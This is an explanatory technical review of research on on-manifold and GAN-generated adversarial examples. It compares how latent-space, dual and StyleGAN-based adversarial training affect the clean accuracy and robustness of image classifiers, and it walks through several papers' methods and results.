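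This explanation depends on where natural pictures lie among all possible ones. A 28-by-28 greyscale picture has 784 pixel values, and nearly every combination of values looks like static. Handwritten digits differ in far fewer ways, such as slant, thickness and the size of a loop. If a few numbers are enough to describe them, the digits form a thin surface inside the space of all pictures. Researchers call this surface the data manifold. An adversarial image on the surface is called on-manifold, and any other is off-manifold. Nobody knows the true surface for photographs, so in practice "on-manifold" means that a generative model can produce the picture.

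### Searching a generator's codes

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, first checked where norm-bounded attacks move images. They built a dataset called FONTS by drawing the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces and randomly shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating them. Because they had written the drawing program, they knew the exact manifold of images it could draw. For each adversarial image, they looked for the nearest image on this manifold. It was almost always the original letter, which meant that the attack had moved the image almost straight off the manifold.

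A well-trained classifier has a loss near zero on natural pictures, so moving along the surface hardly changes the loss. The direction in which the loss rises fastest must therefore lead away from the surface. This argument is only approximate, because if the loss were exactly zero everywhere on the surface, there would be no on-manifold adversarial examples.

To find such examples, Stutz and colleagues used a VAE-GAN, a generative model with an encoder that compresses a picture into a short code and a decoder that turns a code back into a picture. They encoded a picture $x$ as $z$ and searched for a small change $\zeta$ to the code that raised the classifier's loss on the decoded picture:

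$$\max_{\zeta} \; L(\theta, \mathrm{dec}(z + \zeta), y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\zeta\|_\infty \le \eta .$$

This is the norm-bounded attack, except that it limits changes to the code instead of the pixels. Each code had ten numbers, each of which could change by up to 0.3, and the search took 40 gradient steps. A person could describe the resulting changes, such as an 8 without its tail or a pullover without its collar.

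A change to the code can also turn a 5 into a 6. Stutz and colleagues therefore count an image as an on-manifold adversarial example only if the original label is still the most probable one under the true distribution of images and labels. They could not calculate those probabilities for real data. Instead, they trained a separate VAE-GAN for each class, since a decoder trained only on 5s should generate only 5s.

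### Why these examples might raise clean accuracy

If a classifier mislabels an on-manifold example that could occur naturally, it has made an ordinary error on an image that the test set happened not to include. Stutz and colleagues conclude that robustness to on-manifold examples is essentially generalisation, meaning accuracy on new natural images. Training on these examples should therefore raise clean accuracy.

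They tested this on FONTS, the handwritten characters of EMNIST, the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST, and the celebrity faces of CelebA, which they sorted into male and female. For the first three, they trained small networks on between 250 and 40,000 pictures, with five networks at each size. Half of each training batch was clean and half was adversarial. They published the test errors as curves, without a table of values. On FONTS, on-manifold training gave a considerably lower clean error than ordinary training, especially when there were few training pictures. The benefit was smaller but still clear on EMNIST, and smaller again on Fashion-MNIST and CelebA, where the VAE-GANs produced less realistic pictures.

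The quality of the generator probably explains much of that decline. When Stutz and colleagues replaced the generator with a search over six numbers that shift, shear, scale and rotate an image, the gain returned on both EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST. This gain was larger than the one from applying the same transformations at random, so searching for hard cases helped beyond adding variety.

On-manifold training did not protect against norm-bounded attacks, which in these tests could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attacks' success rate stayed about the same however low the error on clean images fell. In tests with fully connected networks, it stayed near 100% unless the training had included pixel attacks. The lack of protection is to be expected, because a search over ten-number codes trains the classifier along at most ten directions around each picture, whereas a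 pixel attack on a 28-by-28 picture has 784 directions available.

Stutz and colleagues explain the usual loss of accuracy from adversarial training in the same way. Norm-bounded attacks add patterns that never occur in natural pictures, and the network has to learn to handle these as well as the task itself. This harder task needs more data, and on FONTS adversarial training matched the clean accuracy of ordinary training when it had about 1.5 to 2 times as many pictures. They also dispute the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues because its attacker changes the true label, though they accept that this depends on how one defines an adversarial example. In his later thesis, *Understanding and Improving Robustness and Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2022), Stutz still found no inherent trade-off, but he listed severe overfitting as another practical problem of adversarial training.

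### Training on latent and pixel attacks together

Letters and small pictures of clothing have little texture, and a classifier may rely on texture much more in photographs. Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020), in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, therefore moved the experiment to ImageNet photographs. They took 69,480 training and 7,200 test photographs from ten broad classes and trained StyleGAN, a GAN known for realism, on the training set. For each photograph $x$, they searched for the code $w$ whose generated picture $g(w)$ matched it best in both pixel values and a measure of visual similarity, then replaced the photograph with $g(w)$. Every picture in the new dataset, On-Manifold ImageNet, has an exact code because it was generated from one.

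They trained a ResNet-50 in several ways. Pixel training used PGD with a cap of 4/255, and latent training allowed each number in the code to change by up to 0.02. Dual manifold adversarial training runs both attacks on every picture and adds the losses:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty < \varepsilon} L(\theta, g(w_i) + \delta, y_i) \; + \max_{\|\lambda\|_\infty < \eta} L(\theta, g(w_i + \lambda), y_i) \Big].$$

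The table gives accuracy on the generated test pictures, with 50 steps for both test attacks.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under pixel attack | Accuracy under latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.72% | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| Pixel attacks | 73.31% | 38.88% | 7.23% |
| Latent attacks, one step | 80.77% | 0.03% | 20.19% |
| Latent attacks, five steps | 78.10% | 0.25% | 27.53% |
| Pixel and latent attacks | 77.96% | 37.86% | 20.53% |

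Latent training raised clean accuracy by three to six points but gave the network no protection against pixel attacks, much as Stutz and colleagues had found. Dual training had clean accuracy 3.2 points higher than ordinary training and robust accuracy only one point lower than pixel training. With 7,200 test pictures, the sampling error is about half a point either way. Lin and colleagues give one figure for each method, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

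The gain over ordinary training also depended on the adversarial training method. Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with TRADES, which combines the loss on clean pictures with a penalty when an attack changes the classifier's output. Adding latent attacks raised clean accuracy from 69.88% to 73.17%, still below the 74.72% of ordinary training.

The ordinary network's results show a limit to the idea that on-manifold examples are just generalisation errors. The network labelled about three-quarters of the clean pictures correctly, yet the latent attack found an error close to nearly every one. Each of these misclassified pictures might occur naturally, but together they must be rare, or clean accuracy would be far lower. The attack searches for hard pictures regardless of how common they are, so removing these errors may not improve clean accuracy much. Some of the pictures may also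 be unnatural. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness* (2020) asked whether the latent attack might mostly exploit odd behaviour in the generator.

### Attacks absent from training

Lin and colleagues also tested seven attacks that none of the networks had been trained on. Fog and snow overlay the picture with weather patterns, elastic warps it, Gabor adds striped noise, and JPEG alters the compressed version of the file. The other two limit the total change to the pixels in different ways. The attacks were weaker than the most extreme settings in the benchmark that most of them came from. Ordinary training gave at most 1.7% accuracy against any of them.

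| Unseen attack | Pixel training | Latent training, five steps | Dual training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 19.76% | 22.39% | 31.78% |
| Snow | 46.39% | 28.38% | 51.19% |
| Elastic | 50.32% | 48.74% | 56.09% |
| Gabor | 50.43% | 5.19% | 51.61% |
| JPEG | 10.23% | 0.49% | 14.31% |
| $\ell_2$ | 41.98% | 5.92% | 51.36% |
| $\ell_1$ | 21.21% | 14.67% | 29.68% |

Dual training did best on all seven attacks, beating pixel training by between one percentage point (Gabor) and 12 (fog). Average accuracy across the attacks was 40.9% after dual training, 34.3% after pixel training and 18.0% after latent training. Latent training alone helped most against warping, snow and fog, which change a picture's shape or overall appearance, and did little against Gabor's fine stripes.

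It is less clear why dual training did better. A NeurIPS reviewer asked whether the on-manifold examples mattered or whether any second type of attack would have helped as much. Lin and colleagues did not include the obvious control, a network trained on pixel attacks and a second type such as rotations.

They did test the networks on the original photographs. Clean accuracy was 67.21% after ordinary training, 71.08% after pixel training, 79.15% after one-step latent training and 74.72% after dual training. Dual training also kept its lead on unseen attacks, by an average of 6.2 points over pixel training, the same as on the generated pictures. (This leaves out the $\ell_1$ attack, whose reported accuracies for four of the five networks, including both in this comparison, match the generated-picture results to the second decimal, probably by mistake.)

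However, all of these networks had trained on StyleGAN's versions of the photographs. The ordinary network lost 7.5 points when it was tested on real pictures instead of generated ones, so the two kinds of picture differ in ways that affect a classifier. The 12-point advantage of one-step latent training may partly reflect this drop. The experiment didn't include a network given ordinary training on the real photographs, so a developer can't tell from it whether latent training would do better than that.

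### The intrinsic-dimension account

In *Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training*, Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues (2025) generalised the contrast, proposing that off-manifold examples improve robustness and on-manifold examples improve generalisation. They wanted to explain why adversarial training affects image classifiers and language models differently. The preprint, *Exploiting the Layered Intrinsic Dimensionality of Deep Models for Practical Adversarial Training* (Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues, 2024), cites a drop of 8% in clean accuracy and a gain of 40% in robustness for CIFAR-10 images. For AGNEWS, a collection of news articles sorted by topic, it cites gains of about 1% in clean accuracy and 10% in robustness.

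Their explanation uses intrinsic dimension, the smallest number of variables that can describe a set of points. Altinisik and colleagues estimated it from the distances between each point and its two nearest neighbours. If the points fill $I$ dimensions evenly, a fraction $\mu^{-I}$ of them have a second neighbour more than $\mu$ times as far away as the first. For half of the points, the ratio of the two distances therefore exceeds $2^{1/I}$, which is 2 along a line and 1.035 in 20 dimensions. This relationship makes it possible to estimate $I$ from the observed ratios. Altinisik and colleagues did this for the activations, the numbers that a network computes at each layer, and divided the result by the layer's width.

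A low value means that natural inputs vary in few of the available directions, so an attack has many ways to leave the manifold. Salvatore and colleagues used the same nearest-neighbour method to estimate that the natural pictures in a CIFAR-10 class have about 20 dimensions out of 3,072. On average, only 20/3,072, or 0.65%, of the squared length of a random pixel change would then lie along the manifold.

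Altinisik and colleagues measured how far adversarial inputs leave the manifold of natural inputs. They found the main directions in which natural inputs' activations vary at each layer, then calculated how much of an adversarial input's activations those directions could not reproduce. In three image classifiers on CIFAR-10 (ViT, DeiT and VGG-13), this remainder was largest in the early layers, where intrinsic dimension was low relative to width. In the language models BERT and RoBERTa, it grew towards the last layer. Standard adversarial training perturbs the input, so it produces mostly off-manifold examples for images and more on-manifold ones for text.

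Evidence from Salvatore and colleagues supports the robustness half of the account. They collected pictures that a classifier assigned to a class with over 90% confidence and measured how many dimensions the pictures filled. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the pictures filled about 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions, compared with about 10 for real pictures on the same measure. Each picture began as random noise, which favours a high count, but across 18 networks the count was lower where robust accuracy was higher. Off-manifold training may work by removing unnatural pictures from the regions that the classifier assigns to each class.

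The evidence for the half about generalisation is weaker. Altinisik and colleagues took the link between on-manifold examples and clean accuracy largely from earlier work, including Stutz and colleagues', so their measurements don't test it independently. For the 2025 version, they ran adversarial training at different layers of VGG, BERT and LLaMA-2, and reported better generalisation where intrinsic dimension was higher. But the layers differ in more than dimension, because attacking a late layer leaves the earlier ones without adversarial training, which could by itself preserve clean accuracy and reduce robustness.

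Their results on text are also mixed. When they attacked later and later layers of BERT, robustness rose with the share of off-manifold examples, but clean accuracy stayed about the same instead of falling. A method that perturbs the first layer, where examples should be mostly on-manifold, raised clean accuracy by 0.3 to 1.0 points in four comparisons and lowered it by 0.9 and 1.4 points in the other two.

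### When a generated image has the wrong label

On-manifold training can raise clean accuracy only if the generator covers the real distribution and preserves the label. Poor coverage appears to have reduced the gain on Fashion-MNIST and CelebA. A generator may produce convincing images but omit whole kinds of natural ones, and the classifier then learns nothing about the omitted kinds from the generated images.

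Stutz and colleagues tested whether the method needs correct labels. They replaced the separate generators with one VAE-GAN for all classes and cut the permitted change in the code from 0.3 to 0.1 to keep the labels correct, but some images still changed class. Clean accuracy on both FONTS and EMNIST was then slightly below that of ordinary training, so the benefit had disappeared.

A small example shows how a few wrong labels can do this. Suppose a developer has 10,000 ordinary pictures, half cats and half dogs, and generates one adversarial version of each. In 4% of the generated pictures, a cat has turned into a dog but kept the label "cat". If these 400 pictures looked like dogs of every kind, the 10,000 correctly labelled dogs (5,000 ordinary and 5,000 generated) would outnumber them, and a classifier that follows the majority would lose no accuracy.

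But pictures change class where the classes look most alike, so the 400 mislabeled pictures will probably resemble the dogs that look most like cats, such as small fluffy ones. If 150 of the ordinary pictures show such dogs, the training set contains 300 pictures of them labeled "dog" (the 150 originals and a generated version of each) and 400 labeled "cat". The classifier therefore learns to label small fluffy dogs as cats. These dogs make up 1.5% of ordinary pictures, so clean accuracy falls by 1.5 points.

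More generally, let $c$ be the share of generated pictures that have crossed and $s$ the share of ordinary pictures that look like them. The classifier learns the wrong label when $c > 2s$. It then loses $s$ in clean accuracy, which is less than $c/2$, or two points here. Without the ordinary pictures in training, it learns the wrong label when $c > s$, and the loss can approach four points. These limits assume that the classifier can treat fluffy dogs separately from other dogs. If it can't, the error may spread to other dogs.

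Losses of this size would cancel much of the gain Lin and colleagues measured. They used one generator for all ten classes and relied on a small cap to preserve the labels. Wrong labels could help explain why five-step latent training gave lower clean accuracy than one-step training, since a stronger search moves more images across the class boundary. It is equally possible that the harder examples took up more of the network's capacity.

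### What the account predicts for concept-based images

No experiment has tested this, but if concept-based images are on-manifold, training on them should raise clean accuracy or leave it roughly unchanged, contrary to what the attack's designers warned. It should also give almost no protection against norm-bounded attacks, so a developer who wanted both kinds of protection would have to train on both kinds of adversarial image.

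The favourable half of the prediction may not hold. Latent training starts from every training picture and moves a short distance, so its examples stay spread over the whole training set, whereas concept-based images cluster around a few objects. Wrong labels are another risk. Annotators in the attack's user study rejected 3.5% or 11.9% of pictures, depending on the selection rule. If all the rejected pictures had wrong labels, the limit of $c/2$ would allow a loss of up to about two points at the lower rate and six at the higher.

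The images may also be partly off-manifold, because a diffusion model would be unlikely to draw the victim-specific patterns that the attack seems to add. If so, the account implies that training on them would lower clean accuracy somewhat and perhaps add a little robustness to pixel attacks. Developers could check whether the images are off-manifold before training, by applying the layer measurement of Altinisik and colleagues to concept-based images and unattacked pictures from the same diffusion model.

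## Two GAN-based training sets with opposite effects on clean accuracy

Latent training raised clean accuracy by making small changes to existing training pictures. Training on new pictures that a GAN generates from random codes can raise or lower it. In *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training*, Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers on adversarial images from two GANs. Images from their own method raised clean accuracy by about half a point, while images from the attack of Song and colleagues lowered it by more than a point. They attribute the difference to image quality. Quality probably matters, but the experiments also differed in their datasets, in how far the search for adversarial images could go, and probably in how many images had the wrong label.

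### Searching the codes of a class-conditional GAN

Song and colleagues used an auxiliary classifier GAN, or AC-GAN. Its generator $g$ takes a list of random numbers $z$ and a class label, so a developer can request the digit 3 and get many different images of it. Besides the usual discriminator, the model has an auxiliary classifier $c$, which learns to classify both real and generated images. Training rewards the generator for images that the auxiliary classifier assigns to the requested class.

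The attacker chooses a true class $y_s$ and a wrong label $y_t$, draws a random code $z^0$, and searches for a nearby code that minimises

$$-\log f(y_t \mid g(z, y_s)) \;+\; \frac{\lambda_1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\big(|z_i - z_i^0| - \varepsilon,\, 0\big) \;-\; \lambda_2 \log c(y_s \mid g(z, y_s)).$$

Here $f(y \mid x)$ and $c(y \mid x)$ are the probabilities that the victim and the auxiliary classifier assign to label $y$. The first term falls as the victim's probability for the wrong label rises. The second penalises each of the $m$ code values that moves more than $\varepsilon$ from its starting point, since otherwise the search might end at the same picture every time. The third is meant to preserve the true label, and it grows as the auxiliary classifier's probability for that label falls.

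The search runs for up to 500 gradient steps on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and up to 200 on house numbers and celebrity faces. If the victim doesn't give the chosen wrong label by then, the search restarts from a new random code. The victim therefore mislabels every finished picture, but the picture may no longer show the right class. The auxiliary classifier can't reliably check this, because a picture it labels correctly may not look realistic to a person, as *AT-GAN* (2019) notes.

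Song and colleagues therefore showed each picture to five paid workers and took the majority vote as its true label. Workers could choose "N/A" for a picture that belonged to no class. On real MNIST digits, the majority matched the official label 99.6% of the time. The table gives success rates against networks adversarially trained against norm-bounded attacks. A generated picture counts as a success only if the majority chose the intended class.

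| Test collection | Norm-bounded attack, any wrong label | Generated images, chosen wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 10.4% | 85.2% |
| SVHN house numbers | 59.9% | 84.2% |
| CelebA faces, male or female | 20.5% | 91.1% |

Two other MNIST networks came with a mathematical guarantee that changing each pixel by up to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, could fool them on at most 35.0% and 5.8% of training pictures, respectively. Generated images, made here to produce any wrong label, fooled them in 86.6% and 88.8% of cases. The guarantee covers only small changes to existing pictures, so these results don't contradict it.

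Every finished picture fools the victim classifier, so the failures in the table are pictures that people did not accept as the intended class: 14.8% for MNIST, 15.8% for SVHN and 8.9% for CelebA. The rejections clustered in some classes. People rejected about half of the 1s generated against the two networks with guarantees (52% and 43%). An attacker can discard the bad pictures, but a developer who trains on the whole batch without checking would teach the classifier many wrong labels. Song and colleagues called for new training methods but did not train a classifier on their images.

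### Small steps through StyleGAN

Poursaeed and colleagues changed more of StyleGAN's inputs than Lin and colleagues, who later adapted the same GAN to ImageNet photographs. StyleGAN turns a random code into a set of style variables, which control the picture at each of the network's 18 layers. In a model trained on bedrooms, the early layers determine the camera's viewpoint, the middle ones the furniture, and the last ones the colours and materials. Each layer also receives random noise, which affects only fine detail, such as the exact grain of a surface.

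The attack starts from a random picture $g(s^0, n^0)$, where $s$ stands for the style variables and $n$ for the noise. It finds the class $\ell$ that the classifier considers least likely and moves towards it:

$$s^{t+1} = s^{t} - \alpha_s\, \mathrm{sign}\, \nabla_{s} L\big(\theta, g(s^t, n^t), \ell\big), \qquad n^{t+1} = n^{t} - \alpha_n\, \mathrm{sign}\, \nabla_{n} L\big(\theta, g(s^t, n^t), \ell\big).$$

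These are PGD's signed steps applied to StyleGAN's inputs instead of pixels. The sign is negative because the attack lowers the loss for a wrong label instead of raising it for the right one. The attack can change the style, the noise or both, and it stops as soon as the classifier mislabels the image. The style step size $\alpha_s$ was 0.004 for both datasets. The noise step size $\alpha_n$ was 0.2 for LSUN, a collection of photographs of scenes and objects, and 0.1 for CelebA-HQ, which has 30,000 high-resolution celebrity faces.

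For training, Poursaeed and colleagues kept only images that fooled the classifier within ten steps. They describe the attack as having no norm limit. That is true of the pixels, but each signed step moves a style variable by at most the step size, so ten steps can move it by at most 0.04 in total. On LSUN, style attacks needed 6.8 steps on average and noise attacks 3.7, and the cap excluded any that took more than ten.

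They also attacked StyleGAN's layers a few at a time, such as layers 1–2 and then 3–4. Some training images therefore differed from their starting images in layout, and others only in colour or texture. The classifier trained on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images.

Clean accuracy rose in every test. It went from 88.9% to 89.5% on LSUN's ten scene classes, such as bedrooms and kitchens. It also rose from 95.7% to 96.2% for telling male from female faces in CelebA-HQ, and from 96.1% to 96.5% on CIFAR-10. A classifier trained on LSUN to tell cars from cats improved from 94.2% to 94.7% on LSUN's test pictures, and from 91.4% to 92.0% on car and cat photographs from ImageNet, which it was not trained on.

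These gains are small, and Poursaeed and colleagues report one figure for each network, with no spread over repeated runs. If a tenth of the CelebA-HQ faces were used for testing, the sampling error on each accuracy would be nearly 0.4 points, although testing both networks on the same faces makes the comparison more precise. An earlier draft, *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues, 2019), gives the original LSUN network's accuracy as 87.7% in its text and 88.9% in its table. That discrepancy is twice the gain, though the 2021 version has 88.9% in both places. The best evidence for a real effect is that accuracy rose on every dataset.

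Poursaeed and colleagues also trained networks on a weak norm-bounded pixel attack of only two or five steps, to check whether a short search was enough to protect clean accuracy. Accuracy still fell, to 88.4% with two steps and 87.8% with five on LSUN, and to 95.1% and 94.6% on CelebA-HQ. A short search therefore doesn't explain the gain by itself, and the kind of change made to the image seems to matter too.

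### Robustness to other attacks

Poursaeed and colleagues then tested the LSUN network on four attacks it had not trained on: PGD, a spatial attack that shifts pixels' positions slightly, a recolouring attack that changes the picture's colours, and a perceptual attack that limits the change by a neural network's measure of visual similarity. For comparison, they also tested networks trained on each of these attacks. The table gives accuracy under each attack.

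| Training | Clean | StyleGAN attack | PGD | Spatial | Recolouring | Perceptual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN attack | 89.5% | 78.4% | 39.4% | 47.8% | 52.3% | 28.9% |
| PGD | 81.2% | 6.3% | 56.7% | 5.1% | 37.9% | 2.8% |
| AdvProp | 89.4% | 7.8% | 57.6% | 6.0% | 38.5% | 3.5% |
| Spatial attack | 76.3% | 5.4% | 3.1% | 66.0% | 4.1% | 2.2% |
| Recolouring attack | 88.6% | 4.7% | 7.3% | 0.4% | 60.7% | 1.7% |
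| Perceptual attack | 72.4% | 18.3% | 40.1% | 46.3% | 42.5% | 30.1% |

The most accurate network against each attack had trained on that kind of attack, but training on StyleGAN images protected far more broadly than training on PGD, spatial changes or recolouring. Only perceptual adversarial training came close on the unseen attacks, and its clean accuracy was 17 points lower.

Poursaeed and colleagues summarise each row by its average over unseen attacks, 42.1% for their method and 36.5% for perceptual training. These averages are not directly comparable because the set of unseen attacks differs from row to row. On the three attacks that neither network had trained on (PGD, spatial and recolouring), the averages are 46.5% and 43.0%, a gap of 3.5 points instead of 5.6. The published average for AdvProp, 22.7%, includes PGD even though AdvProp trains on pixel attacks. Without PGD, it would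 be 14.0%.

The 39.4% under PGD is surprising, because Lin and colleagues and Stutz and colleagues both found that latent training gave their networks almost no protection against pixel attacks. StyleGAN's noise inputs might explain the difference. Changing the noise alters fine detail all over the picture, somewhat as a pixel attack does, whereas Lin and colleagues searched only over style codes.

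The 39.4% figure may also reflect a weaker test. The latent-trained networks of Lin and colleagues kept 17% to 22% accuracy under a one-step pixel attack but lost almost all of it with 50 steps. Poursaeed and colleagues don't give the number of steps or the cap alongside their PGD result. Until someone repeats the test with a strong attack such as AutoAttack, 39.4% is best read as an upper bound, and the true figure could be much lower.

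The 78.4% accuracy under the StyleGAN attack raises a similar doubt, because it is unclear from the description whether the test images were built against the newly trained classifier or the original one. Images built against the original would be an easier test. The other rows suggest that new images were built for each network. Images built for one network often fail to fool another, yet the networks with other training labelled at most 18.3% of them correctly.

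### The same kind of training with the older attack

In a supplement, Poursaeed and colleagues repeated adversarial training with images from Song and colleagues' basic attack, the version without added pixel noise. They used the same classifier designs as Song and colleagues. The table shows these results alongside those for StyleGAN images. In each row, "under attack" refers to the attack used in that row's training.

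| Training images | Test collection | Clean, before | Clean, after | Under attack, before | Under attack, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC-GAN | MNIST | 99.5% | 98.2% | 12.8% | 84.5% |
| AC-GAN | SVHN | 97.8% | 96.4% | 14.9% | 86.4% |
| AC-GAN | CelebA | 98.0% | 96.9% | 16.2% | 85.9% |
| StyleGAN | LSUN | 88.9% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 78.4% |
| StyleGAN | CelebA-HQ | 95.7% | 96.2% | 0.0% | 83.6% |
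| StyleGAN | CIFAR-10 | 96.1% | 96.5% | 0.0% | 76.4% |

Both kinds of training gave strong protection against the attack that produced the images. But training on the AC-GAN images lowered clean accuracy by 1.1 to 1.4 points. On MNIST, this more than tripled the error rate, from 0.5% to 1.8%.

Poursaeed and colleagues attribute the drop to how the older attack works. It searches for a picture on which the victim and the auxiliary classifier disagree, and they argue that this requirement makes the pictures worse. As evidence, they used a standard network to extract features from real CelebA-HQ faces and both kinds of adversarial face, then mapped the faces so that those with similar features were close together. The StyleGAN faces mixed with the real ones, while the AC-GAN faces formed more separate clusters.

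The part about disagreeing classifiers does not fit all the results. In their MNIST experiments, Song and colleagues set the weight of the auxiliary classifier, $\lambda_2$, to zero, so it had no effect on the search. If Poursaeed and colleagues kept that setting, the MNIST images were not shaped by disagreement between two classifiers. Yet training on them lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 points, about as much as on SVHN, where the weight was 100.

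The broader claim about image quality is more plausible. When Song and colleagues showed workers a real MNIST digit beside a generated adversarial one, the workers identified the generated one 77% to 78% of the time. StyleGAN's adversarial pictures did better in a different test, where workers judged LSUN pictures one at a time. The workers took 74.7% of ordinary StyleGAN pictures for real, compared with 74.3% of those with adversarial noise and 70.8% of those with adversarial style, so the attack itself made the pictures look only slightly less real.

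The map of faces adds less evidence because its clusters may simply separate blurry pictures from sharp ones. Song and colleagues based their face generator on a model for 64-by-64-pixel pictures, whereas CelebA-HQ faces are 1,024 pixels wide. Adding unattacked AC-GAN faces to the map would have shown whether the generator or the adversarial search caused the separation.

### Wrong labels as a rival explanation

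Wrong labels could account for the whole drop. People rejected 9% to 16% of the AC-GAN pictures in the original study, but the majority vote disagreed with the intended label for only 0.8% of StyleGAN's LSUN pictures. Wrong labels can lower clean accuracy by at most $c/2$, where $c$ is the share of generated images with wrong labels. This limit is between four and eight points for the AC-GAN images, far more than the observed loss, and 0.4 points for the LSUN images, too little to cancel the gain.

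However, the rejection rates come from attacks on adversarially trained networks, while Poursaeed and colleagues probably began from ordinary ones. Attacks on robust networks tend to add more visible traces of the target class, so the AC-GAN training set may have contained fewer wrong labels than these rates suggest. Some rejected pictures were unrecognisable rather than mislabelled, so poor quality and wrong labels overlap. Researchers could separate the two explanations by showing the AC-GAN training images to human judges, removing the rejected ones and training again. If clean accuracy recovered, a developer could keep a mediocre generator and pay for label checks.

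The face results complicate this explanation. Nobody checked the labels of StyleGAN's CelebA-HQ pictures, and in the 2019 draft Poursaeed and colleagues acknowledge that the attack made some women's faces more masculine and removed some men's beards. Such changes could make labels wrong for a classifier that sorts faces by gender. Clean accuracy still rose, so either few labels became wrong or the benefit of the extra images outweighed the harm from wrong labels.

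The attacks also differ in how long they search. Ten small steps leave a StyleGAN picture close to an ordinary one, but the older attack could take hundreds of steps and restart until it succeeded. Lin and colleagues found lower accuracy with five-step latent attacks than with one-step attacks, which also suggests that search length matters, since a longer search finds stranger pictures.

The two training sets were also evaluated on different test collections. CelebA-HQ and CelebA both consist of celebrity faces, but the classifiers, resolutions and starting accuracies were different. Training the same classifier on each kind of image would be a fair comparison, but Poursaeed and colleagues did not report one. The results are good evidence that generated adversarial images can either raise or lower clean accuracy, but weak evidence about which property of the images determines the effect.

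### Does the adversarial search help?

The gain from StyleGAN images could also come from having extra training pictures, whether or not they fool the classifier. Poursaeed and colleagues did not report results for a network trained on unattacked StyleGAN pictures. An earlier paper, *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2019), includes a similar control, comparing random changes from StyleGAN with changes chosen to fool the classifier.

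Their method, adversarial mixing, splits a picture's StyleGAN code into a coarse part and a fine part. The coarse part controls features such as pose and may affect the label, so it stays fixed. The fine part mostly controls colouring, and Gowal and colleagues assume that it doesn't affect the label. For each training picture, the attack replaces the fine part with that of a random picture, then adjusts it by gradient steps to raise the classifier's loss. It tries five of these random starting points. The control, random mixing, uses the fine part of one random picture without adjusting it.

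They trained small networks to recognise four attributes of CelebA faces. One attribute was smiling, and they did not name the other three because the names were sensitive. The table gives clean accuracy.

| Training | Attribute 1 | Smiling | Attribute 3 | Attribute 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.49% | 90.22% | 83.52% | 78.05% |
| PGD, cap 8/255 | 95.22% | 89.29% | 79.46% | 74.39% |
| Random mixing | 96.70% | 90.36% | 84.49% | 76.41% |
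| Adversarial mixing | 97.56% | 92.29% | 85.65% | 79.47% |

Adversarial mixing raised clean accuracy on all four attributes, by 1.1 to 2.1 points. Random mixing raised it by less than a point on three and lowered it on the fourth. Both methods used the same generator, so access to StyleGAN pictures can't explain the difference. Adversarial mixing also gave much more protection when the attacker used the same method with ten starting points. Under that attack, accuracy on smiling was 74.55% after adversarial mixing, 23.51% after random mixing and 18.60% after ordinary training.

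Random changes did better in some other tests. Gowal and colleagues coloured handwritten digits red, green or blue and trained a linear classifier with the help of a StyleGAN that had been trained on equal numbers of each colour. Random mixing reached 88.55% accuracy and adversarial mixing 85.07%. When 99.9% of the digits used to train the generator were red, random mixing fell to 53.56%, while adversarial mixing stayed at 85.00%. Adversarial mixing seems to help most when the generator rarely produces the variations the classifier needs, because random sampling already finds common ones.

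In a different setting, Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, found that random changes were often enough. He used generative models to add natural changes, such as snow, to pictures of street signs. He trained classifiers on pictures with clear weather and light snow, then tested them on pictures with the heaviest snow. Ordinary training gave 52.8% accuracy, random changes from the generator gave about 68%, and a gradient search for the worst change gave 58.3%.

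Robey also tested the effect of generator quality more directly than Poursaeed and colleagues did. He saved copies of one generator at eight stages of its training, from 10 steps to 4,000, and trained a classifier with each. The earliest copy produced little but noise, and its classifier did no better than one with ordinary training. Accuracy was higher with the better-trained copies. This supports the image-quality explanation only indirectly, because Robey measured accuracy on pictures with changed contrast rather than ordinary ones.

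### Criticisms of adversarial mixing

Poursaeed and colleagues criticise adversarial mixing because it needs a StyleGAN code for every training picture, which they consider too computationally demanding for large collections. The software that Gowal and colleagues published runs 2,000 optimisation steps for each picture, or about 400 million for the 202,599 faces in CelebA. These steps only have to be run once, but sampling new pictures from StyleGAN avoids them altogether. Poursaeed and colleagues also object, fairly, that the experiments used small pictures (the faces were 64 pixels wide) and did not test attacks of other kinds.

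On unbiased data, adversarial mixing did worse than random mixing in only one result, with a linear classifier, which Gowal and colleagues attribute to unstable training. With a convolutional network, the kind developers commonly use for images, adversarial mixing was slightly more accurate on unbiased digits, at 99.19% against 99.11%.

The objection to changing only fine detail is the weakest. The masculine faces and missing beards in the draft by Poursaeed and colleagues suggest that coarse changes in style can alter labels such as gender, although Poursaeed and colleagues say they do not. Gowal and colleagues gave up some variety to make the labels more likely to stay correct, which is sensible when nobody will check the pictures by hand.

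### From faces and bedrooms to other classifiers

All of these tasks are narrow. The classifiers sorted ten digits, ten kinds of scene, ten CIFAR-10 classes, cars and cats, or faces by a single attribute. StyleGAN works best on image collections like these, where every picture has a similar subject and layout. Poursaeed and colleagues mention that StyleGAN models exist for ImageNet, but they did not use one to train a classifier for its thousand classes. The losses with AC-GAN images suggest that small gains on simple tasks may disappear or turn into losses with a less convincing generator.

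Each defence also depends on one generator per dataset, and the high accuracy under generative attack (76% to 84% for StyleGAN) applies to images from that same generator. The experiments did not test a StyleGAN-trained classifier against attacks using images from another GAN or a diffusion model. The unseen attacks in the LSUN test all make limited changes to an existing image, whereas a concept-based attack uses an entirely new one. The 42% average accuracy against warped, recoloured and noisy images is therefore a poor guide to accuracy against concept-based attacks.

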